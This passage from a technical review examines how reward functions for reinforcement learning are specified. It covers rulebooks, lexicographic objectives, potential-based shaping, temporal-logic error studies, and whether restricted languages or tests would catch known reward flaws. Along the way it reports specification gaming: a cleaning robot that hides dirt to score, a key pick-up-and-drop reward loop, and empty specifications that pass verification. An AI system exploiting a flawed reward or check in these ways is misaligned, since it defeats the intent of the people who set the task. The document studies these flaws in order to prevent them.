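An author using SPECTRL can't attach a reward to a subtask, weight a constraint, or ask for endless repetition. Every specification therefore corresponds to a loop-free graph of subtasks, which *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) uses to divide a task into parts. SPECTRL also can't express a mere preference. If the author adds staying in the lane to the `ensuring` clause, a car that leaves its lane to pass a cyclist fails the whole task.

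A compiler turns the specification into an automaton that records which subtasks the agent has completed and how well. It also adds shaping rewards for partial progress. An episode that scores higher than another before shaping still does afterwards. This preserves the best policy when actions have deterministic results, which is all that Jothimurugan and colleagues claim. When results are random, two reward functions can rank all single episodes identically but rank gambles between them differently.

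In seven simulated navigation tasks, agents trained with SPECTRL succeeded at least 97% of the time. A rival method that used the graded score directly did poorly on tasks that required remembering where the robot had been, such as visiting places in a set order.

The user still writes the basic conditions as arbitrary functions, so an error in the code for `no_collision` makes the specified task wrong. For the graded reading, the user also supplies a function that measures how close each condition is to being met, which brings back the problem of scale.

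Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2022), in *RLang*, had a different aim, which was to let people give an agent advance knowledge about its environment. An RLang program can describe rewards, the effects of actions, useful policies and more:

```
Factor route_pos := S[0]
Factor gap := S[1]
Goal arrived := route_pos >= 1000
Effect main:
    if gap <= 0:
        Reward -100
```

This is easy to read, but the author can choose the −100 as freely as in Python. A program may also cover only part of the task, and authors can import definitions written in Python. RLang lets an author rule out an action altogether in certain states, which is stronger than any penalty, but it puts no comparable limit on the rewards.

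### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a measure of how badly a whole drive violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. The author then ranks the rules, here from most to least important:

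```
1. energy transferred to people in collisions
2. energy transferred to other objects
3. metres of the route left undone
4. average distance from the lane centre
```

When the rules are completely ranked, the highest-ranked rule on which two drives differ determines which drive is better. A parked car beats one that crashes halfway because the two differ on rule 1 or 2, which both rank above progress. A full drive without a collision beats both. Designers can rank all three without converting metres of progress into an equivalent amount of damage.

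Censi and colleagues prove that an author can add a rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any strict preference it already expresses, whereas adding a term to a weighted sum can reverse any comparison. They also allow incomplete rankings, which leave some drives incomparable until a developer adds more priorities. Authors may merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can still contain weights.

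The author still has to choose a sensible measure for each violation. If a speeding rule gives 1 for any speeding and 0 for none, a car that has exceeded the limit once can't lower its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the excess speed.

nuTonomy's cars used these rules for planning, but reinforcement learning can use a ranking too. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that maximise one reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the next. Under uncertainty, a strict ranking becomes extreme. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, the tiniest improvement in the first objective outweighs any improvement in the second. If every trip carries some risk of a collision, the best policy is to stay parked. An author can avoid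 this by treating a sufficiently small risk as good enough, but then has to choose the acceptable risk, just as with a collision penalty.

Ranked objectives are also harder to learn. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) write that the Bellman equation, which underlies many learning algorithms, does not apply to such objectives. They report that some earlier methods failed to reach the goal, and they call the earlier methods heuristics without guarantees, although Skalse and colleagues had published convergence proofs.

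Driving researchers still use ranked rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts its rules into groups that include safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and adjusts the priorities between groups to match human judgements of recorded drives. By contrast, the reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores for the traffic rules that apply. If each rule scores 0 or 1, breaking any rule lowers the reward by the same amount, however serious the rule, and by less when more rules apply. Writing rules formally therefore doesn't determine how to combine them.

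### Keeping shaping apart from the task

Some systems generate the shaping automatically and allow only the potential-based kind. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, combine this with a ranking. The author marks each requirement as safety (`ensure`), the target (`achieve`) or comfort (`encourage`):

```
ensure     gap > 0
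achieve    route_done = 1
encourage  lane_offset <= 0.5
```

The task reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the target, at a safety violation or when time runs out. The author sets no weights, because the program builds the potential from scores between 0 and 1:

Φ = safe + safe × route + safe × route × centre

The safety score is either 0 or 1, so a collision reduces the whole potential to 0. Comfort has little effect on the potential until the car has made progress.

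Berducci and colleagues state that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Grześ showed that this requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, but their formula doesn't set it to zero. The table gives undiscounted returns for a car that stays centred whenever it drives and starts with a potential of 1.

| Drive | Task reward only | Shaping as printed | Final potential set to zero |
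|---|---|---|---|
| Full route | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Stops safely halfway | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the car is halfway along and has a 40% chance of finishing, and otherwise crashes. Under the task reward alone it should continue, since continuing averages 0.4 and stopping earns 0. With the printed shaping it should stop, since continuing averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and stopping earns 1.

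Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee that shaping can't change which policy is best, but a crash then scores the same as staying parked, and comfort no longer affects which policy is best. Anything the author cares about therefore has to be in the task reward, the termination conditions or a separate constraint. Berducci and colleagues did find more comfortable behaviour in simulated tasks. Guidance during training could explain that, and so could the potential left over at the end.

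*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a version that treats safety as a constraint and builds the potential only from target and comfort requirements. Safety is then a separate part of the task, although comfort still only guides learning.

Simple reward machines allow a neater solution to the ending problem. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' automatic shaping, a program calculates the value of each machine state and uses the negative of that value as the potential. Final states have a value of zero, so their potential is automatically zero. But if the simulator ends an episode while the machine is still in `driving`, someone has to handle that case separately.

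### How well people write and read formal specifications

Mistakes in a formula affect the reward just as mistakes in code do. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying errors in linear temporal logic (LTL) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that nobody in the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they used answers from 90 students to develop test questions, then gave them to three more groups. Participants translated English sentences into LTL and LTL formulas into English.

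| Group | People | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers who had used or studied LTL | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students thinking aloud | 11 | 47% | 24% |

The questions were short, mostly about coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive. Some wrong answers came from reasonable readings of ambiguous English. Excluding these answers would lower the first group's error rate in writing from 47% to about 41%.

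The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". In the driving task, that would give

```
F(arrived) and not collided
```

which only requires that the car has not collided at the first step. A car that crashes later and still reaches its destination satisfies it. When reading, people often misunderstood "until". Half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud forgot that the second condition must eventually hold. Under `stopped U green`, a car waiting for ever at a broken red light violates the formula, but many readers would think it complies.

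Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people judge whether a specification guarantees the intended result, which is the skill an auditor needs. Their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 cases and decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

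Participants answered 45% of cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and were right more often than not about valid specifications but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the people who had it were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English.

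The task was new to all the participants and their training was brief, so experienced engineers might do better on systems they know. But Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers claiming that formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

Better notation may reduce errors. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people answered 65.0% of questions correctly with standard formulas and 86.3% with formulas split into levels. The researchers had removed respondents with low accuracy, so both figures are probably too high for people in general.

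None of these studies had a group that wrote ordinary reward code for the same tasks, so they can't show which approach produces fewer mistakes. Rani and colleagues found that untrained participants wrote goals no more accurately than rewards, and suggest testing reward machines next. Language models can now translate requirements into temporal logic, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that people still have to check the result carefully. Siu and colleagues' participants averaged 45% on a similar task.

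## Which recorded flaws a restricted language would have prevented

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have taken a published reward function with known flaws, rewritten it in a restricted language and trained agents on both versions. The verdicts below on what such a language could have done about each recorded flaw are this reference's own analysis, not findings of the audits.

"Ruled out" means that no valid specification can contain the flaw. "Exposed" means that a program can find the flaw, though usually somebody first has to state what to look for. "Untouched" means that neither is true. The table is based on a composite language with the most useful features of the existing ones. No language described in the previous section has all of these features, so any real language would do worse.

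| Flaw | Verdict | Feature that does the work | Ordinary test of Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential not zero at the end | Ruled out | The compiler writes the shaping reward | Catches it |
| Unsafe shaping | Ruled out if labelled as shaping | The shaping section accepts only a potential | Catches round trips that earn reward |
| Mismatched scales between tasks | Ruled out | One declared range for all tasks | Catches it |
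| Ranking of single states | Ruled out | The author can score only whole episodes | Catches it if it compares episodes |
| Crash preferred to idling | Exposed | Linear terms, declared bounds, a stated preference | Catches it |
| Weak collision penalty | Exposed | The same, plus an acceptable crash rate | Catches it |
| Survival reward for fallen robots | Exposed | A separate reward for each event | Catches it |
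| Reward undefined for some behaviour | Exposed for named events | A list of cases that a program can search for gaps | Catches only what someone tries |
| Redundant terms | Exposed if the formulas overlap | Terms defined by formulas | Catches some, from logged data |
| Silent version change | Exposed | A fingerprint of the whole specification | Catches it |
| Missing terms | Untouched | None | Misses it |
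| Undisclosed weights | Untouched | None | Misses it |
| Tuning to one algorithm | Untouched | None | Misses it |
| Weak tests | Untouched | None | Needs tests of the tests |

### Flaws that an author could no longer write

A restricted language would most clearly have prevented errors in the terminal potential. The person writing the reward supplies only the potential, and the compiler (the program that turns a specification into a working reward) generates the shaping reward and sets the final potential to zero, so the delivery robot could not have gained 10 by falling downstairs. The compiler itself has to be correct, though. Berducci and colleagues' published formula leaves out the final zero, and a mistake like that in the compiler would affect every reward written in the language.

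Unsafe shaping is harder to prevent. One driving reward that Knox and colleagues audited gives 0.5 for each car overtaken. In a language with a separate shaping section, the designer could enter this as a potential equal to 0.5 times the number of cars overtaken so far. A car that overtakes 17 others would then gain 8.5 along the way and lose it at the end, so overtaking could guide learning without changing which policy is best. But a designer who thinks overtaking is part of the task can put the same 0.5 in the task section, and the compiler will accept it. The language would at least have required designers to declare which terms were shaping and which defined the task, which none of the eight focus papers with shaping did.

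A common range would have prevented the scale problem in Meta-World, since a compiler that allows only rewards from 0 to 10 per step would reject the first pick-and-place reward. Mixed units within a single task are harder to prevent. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) argues that reward functions work best when one unit, such as time, money or energy, can express every outcome. A compiler could refuse to add metres to collisions, but the person writing the reward would then have to supply a conversion rate, which is equivalent to choosing a weight.

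Whether a language prevents people from ranking single states depends on its form. The participant in the Hungry Thirsty study whose agent never left the water could have entered the same four numbers in a reward machine. A rulebook whose only rule counts hungry steps would not accept those numbers, and it matches the task metric exactly. A pass-or-fail formula would not accept them either, but it can't express the task, which is to be fed for as many steps as possible. For example, "eventually not hungry" is satisfied by a single meal.

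### Turning "idling beats crashing" into an inequality

Suppose a language allows only weighted sums of quantities and makes the author declare how large each quantity can get over an episode. In an invented notation, the driving reward becomes:

```
term progress     0 to 1000   # metres
term collisions   0 to 1
term off_centre   0 to 7200   # metres, added up over steps

reward = 1 * progress - 100 * collisions - 0.1 * off_centre

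require parked > any drive with collisions = 1
```

(The 7,200 is 2 metres off centre for 3,600 steps.) Write w_p, w_c and w_l for the three weights. Without a discount, the return of any episode is

G = w_p × progress − w_c × collisions − w_l × off_centre

The parked car scores 0. A weighted sum reaches its maximum when every quantity is at one end of its range, so the best possible drive with a collision covers all 1,000 metres in the centre of the lane. The requirement therefore becomes

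1,000 w_p − w_c < 0, or w_c > 1,000 w_p

This is false with weights of 1 and 100. A solver can report the failure and give an example, such as a car that crashes at the end of the route and scores 900. The ten focus papers' rewards all fit this form if the author can define the quantities freely. CaRL's reward doesn't, because it multiplies its factors.

A solver can also search for weights instead of checking given ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this in one version of EARS, their method for fitting a reward to preferences between imagined episodes. Each preference becomes a linear inequality in the weights, and a language model estimates the range of each quantity. Before asking about a pair, the program finds the smallest and largest difference in return allowed by the weights that fit the earlier answers. If both differences have the same sign, those answers already determine the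 preference. In the driving example, an author who prefers the parked car to a crash after 1,000 metres does not need to be asked about a crash after 500.

A solver can show, too, that no weights will do. Suppose the author wants no penalty above 10 to keep training stable, at least 1 for a full drive, and a reward that favours driving only if the car covers a million kilometres per crash:

w_c ≤ 10, 1,000 w_p ≥ 1, w_c ≥ 10⁹ w_p

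The first two conditions require w_c / w_p to be at most 10,000 metres, so the strictest standard they allow is 10 kilometres per crash. Someone adjusting weights by trial and error could spend weeks without learning that the goal is impossible.

All of this depends on the `require` line. Without it, the specification still compiles, and no other language feature prompts its writer to compare a crash with a parked car. Even with the line, a collision penalty of 1,001 is accepted, although the reward still favours driving for a car that crashes about once per kilometre. To detect a penalty that is too weak, the writer must specify an acceptable crash rate, for which Knox and colleagues could give only rough bounds for American society.

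*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) presents a language built around such inequalities. The designer writes a reward program with unknown numbers and states how they must relate, and an algorithm fills them in from expert demonstrations. In one task, an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. If the penalty for dropping the key is smaller than the reward for picking it up, the agent can collect reward by doing both repeatedly. The designer can prevent this by requiring that the two rewards add up to no more than zero, but as in the driving case, someone has to foresee the loop.

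### Checks that need less foresight

A program can find some gaps without a stated preference. With two events, `arrived` and `collided`, a reward machine has four cases to cover at each state. Suppose the author sets separate rewards for arriving without colliding, colliding without arriving, and doing neither. A program that lists the cases will find the missing one, in which a car hits a barrier exactly at its destination. It won't find that a car can avoid the lane penalty by driving across a field, because no event describes being in a field.

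In a reward machine, falling is a separate transition with its own reward, so a fallen robot would not get the survival reward by default. An author could still assign that transition a reward of 1, but only deliberately, and a program could check that no transition into the fallen state gives a reward.

Simple algebra can reveal redundancy in a reward's formulas, such as when terms for distance and speed reward the same thing twice. It cannot detect the overlap between a collision penalty and a repair bill, which depends on what those terms mean.

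To track version changes, a program could compute a fingerprint from the text of the specification and store it with every result. McLean and colleagues would then have known which reward each published Meta-World score came from. The fingerprint would not have caught the physics upgrade that set Ant's contact forces to zero, because the text of the formula stayed the same.

### Rankings that become weights again

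A rulebook ranks the parked car above the crash without a `require` line. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* points to such rankings as one way to avoid explicit weights. But most learning algorithms need a single number, so someone has to convert the ranking into a sum.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a conversion with a proof. Choose a number a greater than 2. With N rules, satisfying rule i earns a^(N−i+1), and a small extra term rewards satisfying the rules by a wide margin. If the margins stay between −a/2 and a/2, a higher-ranked rule always outweighs all the lower ones together. With their value of a = 2.01 and three rules (don't collide, arrive, stay near the lane centre), the rewards are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. Leaving out the margins:

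| Drive | Score |
|---|---|
| Full route | 14.17 |
| Stays parked | 10.13 |
| Crashes halfway | 2.01 |

The order is right, but the driving audit's risk calculation gives

10.13 = 14.17p + 2.01(1 − p), so p = 0.67

An agent that maximises the average score should therefore set off if it completes more than about two trips per crash, a threshold that equals a in this example. Raising the threshold to a million trips per crash would mean a top reward of 10¹⁸, and the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural network training would round away the reward for lane keeping. Veer and colleagues designed the sum for a planner that compares predicted trajectories, where this gamble does not arise. When a ranking is converted for reinforcement learning, the designer must again decide how much risk to accept.

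*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) adjusts the weights while an optimiser runs. In a toy problem, with a suitable schedule, the optimiser reached the correct ranked solution from every starting point tried, but the conditions that would guarantee this are still unknown.

### A driving reward rebuilt as a hierarchy

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) come closest to rewriting the faulty driving rewards. They start from the driving audit and illustrate one of its problems with a car blocked by an obstacle. A person would wait, but an agent may drive into the obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Their remedy is structured like a rulebook but doesn't use a restricted language with a checker. They sort the reward terms into ranked levels, normalise them to a common scale, and make each weight a quarter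 of the one above, following a scheme from *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), which builds a reward from ranked rules in temporal logic. They also add a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles.

They tested the reward at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The comparison here is with the same reward minus the risk penalty.

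| Traffic density | Collisions without risk penalty | Collisions with it | Off road without | Off road with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, but trips that ended off the road rose by almost 10 points. The risk penalty clearly helped. The team compared the full reward only with cut-down versions of itself, so the experiment can't show whether that reward is better than CARLA's or CIRL's.

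Judging by the published numbers, the original flaws appear to remain. A car that stands still loses 0.125 per step for missing its desired speed, and a car that collides at very low speed loses 25. Without a discount, and leaving out the risk penalty, waiting for 200 steps is as bad as bumping into the obstacle, which is the problem the team set out to solve. With a discount factor of 0.99, the car loses at most 12.5 by waiting, so it should wait. The parameter table doesn't give the discount factor.

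The crash comparison has a similar result: a car that drives for 63 steps at the desired speed of 4 metres per second and then crashes scores higher than a parked one. Each step adds two-thirds of a point for progress, and the crash subtracts about 41.7. This again assumes no discount and no risk penalty before the crash. Normalising the terms limits the reward for one step but not for a whole episode, so a language would need declared bounds on both.

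Declared bounds would also have revealed smaller problems in the printed formulas. The comfort term is meant as a penalty, but it has no absolute values, so braking, which is negative acceleration, earns a small reward. The term also divides by the car's speed, so it is undefined when the car is stationary. The code may well handle both cases correctly. A compiler would have rejected the printed formula if the declared bounds had stated that acceleration runs from −8 to 8, that speed can be 0 and that the term must never be positive.

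Other studies of formal rewards address different questions. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), for example, compares temporal logic rewards with heuristic ones on learning speed and policy quality.

### Flaws that a language leaves alone

A compiler cannot determine on its own that a driving reward should account for passengers. A language could require an entry for every item on a standard list, but someone would have to write that list. All ten focus papers failed when checked against the list that Knox and colleagues used.

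Of the five faulty rewards that did more harm as networks grew in experiments by Pan and colleagues, only one had a wrong weight, the kind of error an inequality can express. A specification that rewards average speed on the motorway can be well formed even when the designer wanted short journeys.

A language that makes authors state the discount factor, time step and termination conditions would not have ensured that papers reported them. The training programs already contained them, but nobody copied them into the papers, and an author can leave a specification file unpublished just as easily. A short, readable file would at least take up less space in an appendix than the training program.

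A restricted language would not have stopped designers from tuning rewards to one algorithm, because it narrows the choice of weights but still leaves designers to choose among the valid ones. Zhou and Li tested random choices by filling in their reward programs with numbers that satisfied all the stated inequalities, using three sets for each of three tasks. In the key-and-door task, agents learned faster than with the environment's own sparse reward. In a harder task with several rooms, they needed more training than with the sparse reward. In the third task, they did well early in training and then tended to get worse. Numbers learned from demonstrations worked better in all three tasks. Designers who get a valid but ineffective reward from the solver will presumably try other numbers and watch an agent train, and so begin to overfit the reward to that agent's algorithm.

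A restricted language would not have fixed the weak tests used to reward language models for writing programs, because it would not have added the inputs the tests left out. A formal specification could replace the tests and cover every input, but the reward would then depend on whether the specification is correct.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find unintended ways to maximise a reward, and write that reward machines do not in general address this problem.

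### Would ordinary tests have done as well?

Short Python tests would have caught most of the flaws in the upper part of the table. One test can compare the total reward for a parked car with the total for a car that crashes halfway, and seven of the nine driving rewards that allow this comparison would have failed it. Another can check that the shaping rewards cancel over an episode, and a third that a fallen robot earns nothing. To detect changes between versions, a test can replay a fixed list of actions and compare the return with a stored value. This test would also have caught the missing contact forces, as long as the robot touched the ground, whereas a fingerprint of the formula would not.

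*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows that comparing hand-written policies can reveal a flaw in a reward before training. A cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid can take dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward counts the cells that don't look dirty. Osei built in this flaw deliberately, then ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt averaged 24.0 on the reward and delivered nothing to the bin, while the policy that bins it averaged 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 pieces. An agent trained on a shaped version of the reward also delivered none.

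Osei also proved that, in every episode,

gain in clean-looking cells = dirt delivered + dirt hidden or still being carried

The proof goes through what can happen to each piece of dirt and needs no special language, though it works only because the world is so small. (The totals published for the first agent don't quite fit. It ended with 23 clean-looking cells after starting with 20, but the check of the formula lists a gain of 2.)

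People can also test a reward on recorded episodes. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) checks whether new reward code ranks successful episodes above failed ones, without training another agent. Such tests need enough data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that a set of preferences had to reach a certain size before agreement with it reliably predicted which agents would be preferred after training.

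The solver has the advantage of covering every drive within the bounds. With a collision penalty of 600, a crash halfway scores −100 and the ordinary test passes, but a crash after 900 metres scores 300. The solver finds this immediately, as would a test that tries random crash points, since 40% of them lie beyond 600 metres. The solver can also show that no weights satisfy a set of requirements, which is harder to do with tests.

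The main obstacle may be that people don't write the tests. Only two of the 24 practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had scored example episodes while tuning their latest reward. A language's compiler could reject any reward without a `require` line, which might help more than any other feature in the table.

### Errors that a language adds

Compulsory requirements invite empty ones. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications of programs, and describes how an empty specification, such as one that guarantees only "true", passes verification and can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The training method therefore gives empty specifications no reward. People who need a check to pass have a similar incentive, and they can also write an empty requirement by accident. In the driving example, the line

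```
require parked > any drive with collisions = 2
```

always holds, because the author declared that there is at most one collision.

Wrong bounds are just as dangerous. If the declared limit is 1,000 metres but the real route is 5,000, a solver using that limit will accept a crash penalty of 1,001, even though a car can earn 2,500 before crashing halfway. A program can catch this by comparing the declared ranges with the values observed in training. People's high error rates in writing and reading temporal logic suggest that mistakes in the logic are harder to catch.

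A restricted language can't express some tasks. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver might define success as arriving without a collision, which a weighted sum can't express. Suppose arriving adds w₁ and colliding subtracts w₂. Success should earn 1, so w₁ = 1, and arriving after a collision should earn 0, so w₂ = 1. But then a car that collides and never arrives earns −1 instead of 0. Temporal logic can express this case easily but has trouble with others. *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that most rewards based on logic over finite episodes can use only true-or-false conditions, which often suffice in simple grid worlds but limit the tasks authors can specify for a robot.

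The usual workaround is to let authors define new quantities in ordinary code. "Arrived without a collision" can then be a single term in the weighted sum. The solver can analyze the term's weight but not its definition, so finding a mistake in the definition still takes an ordinary test of the code.
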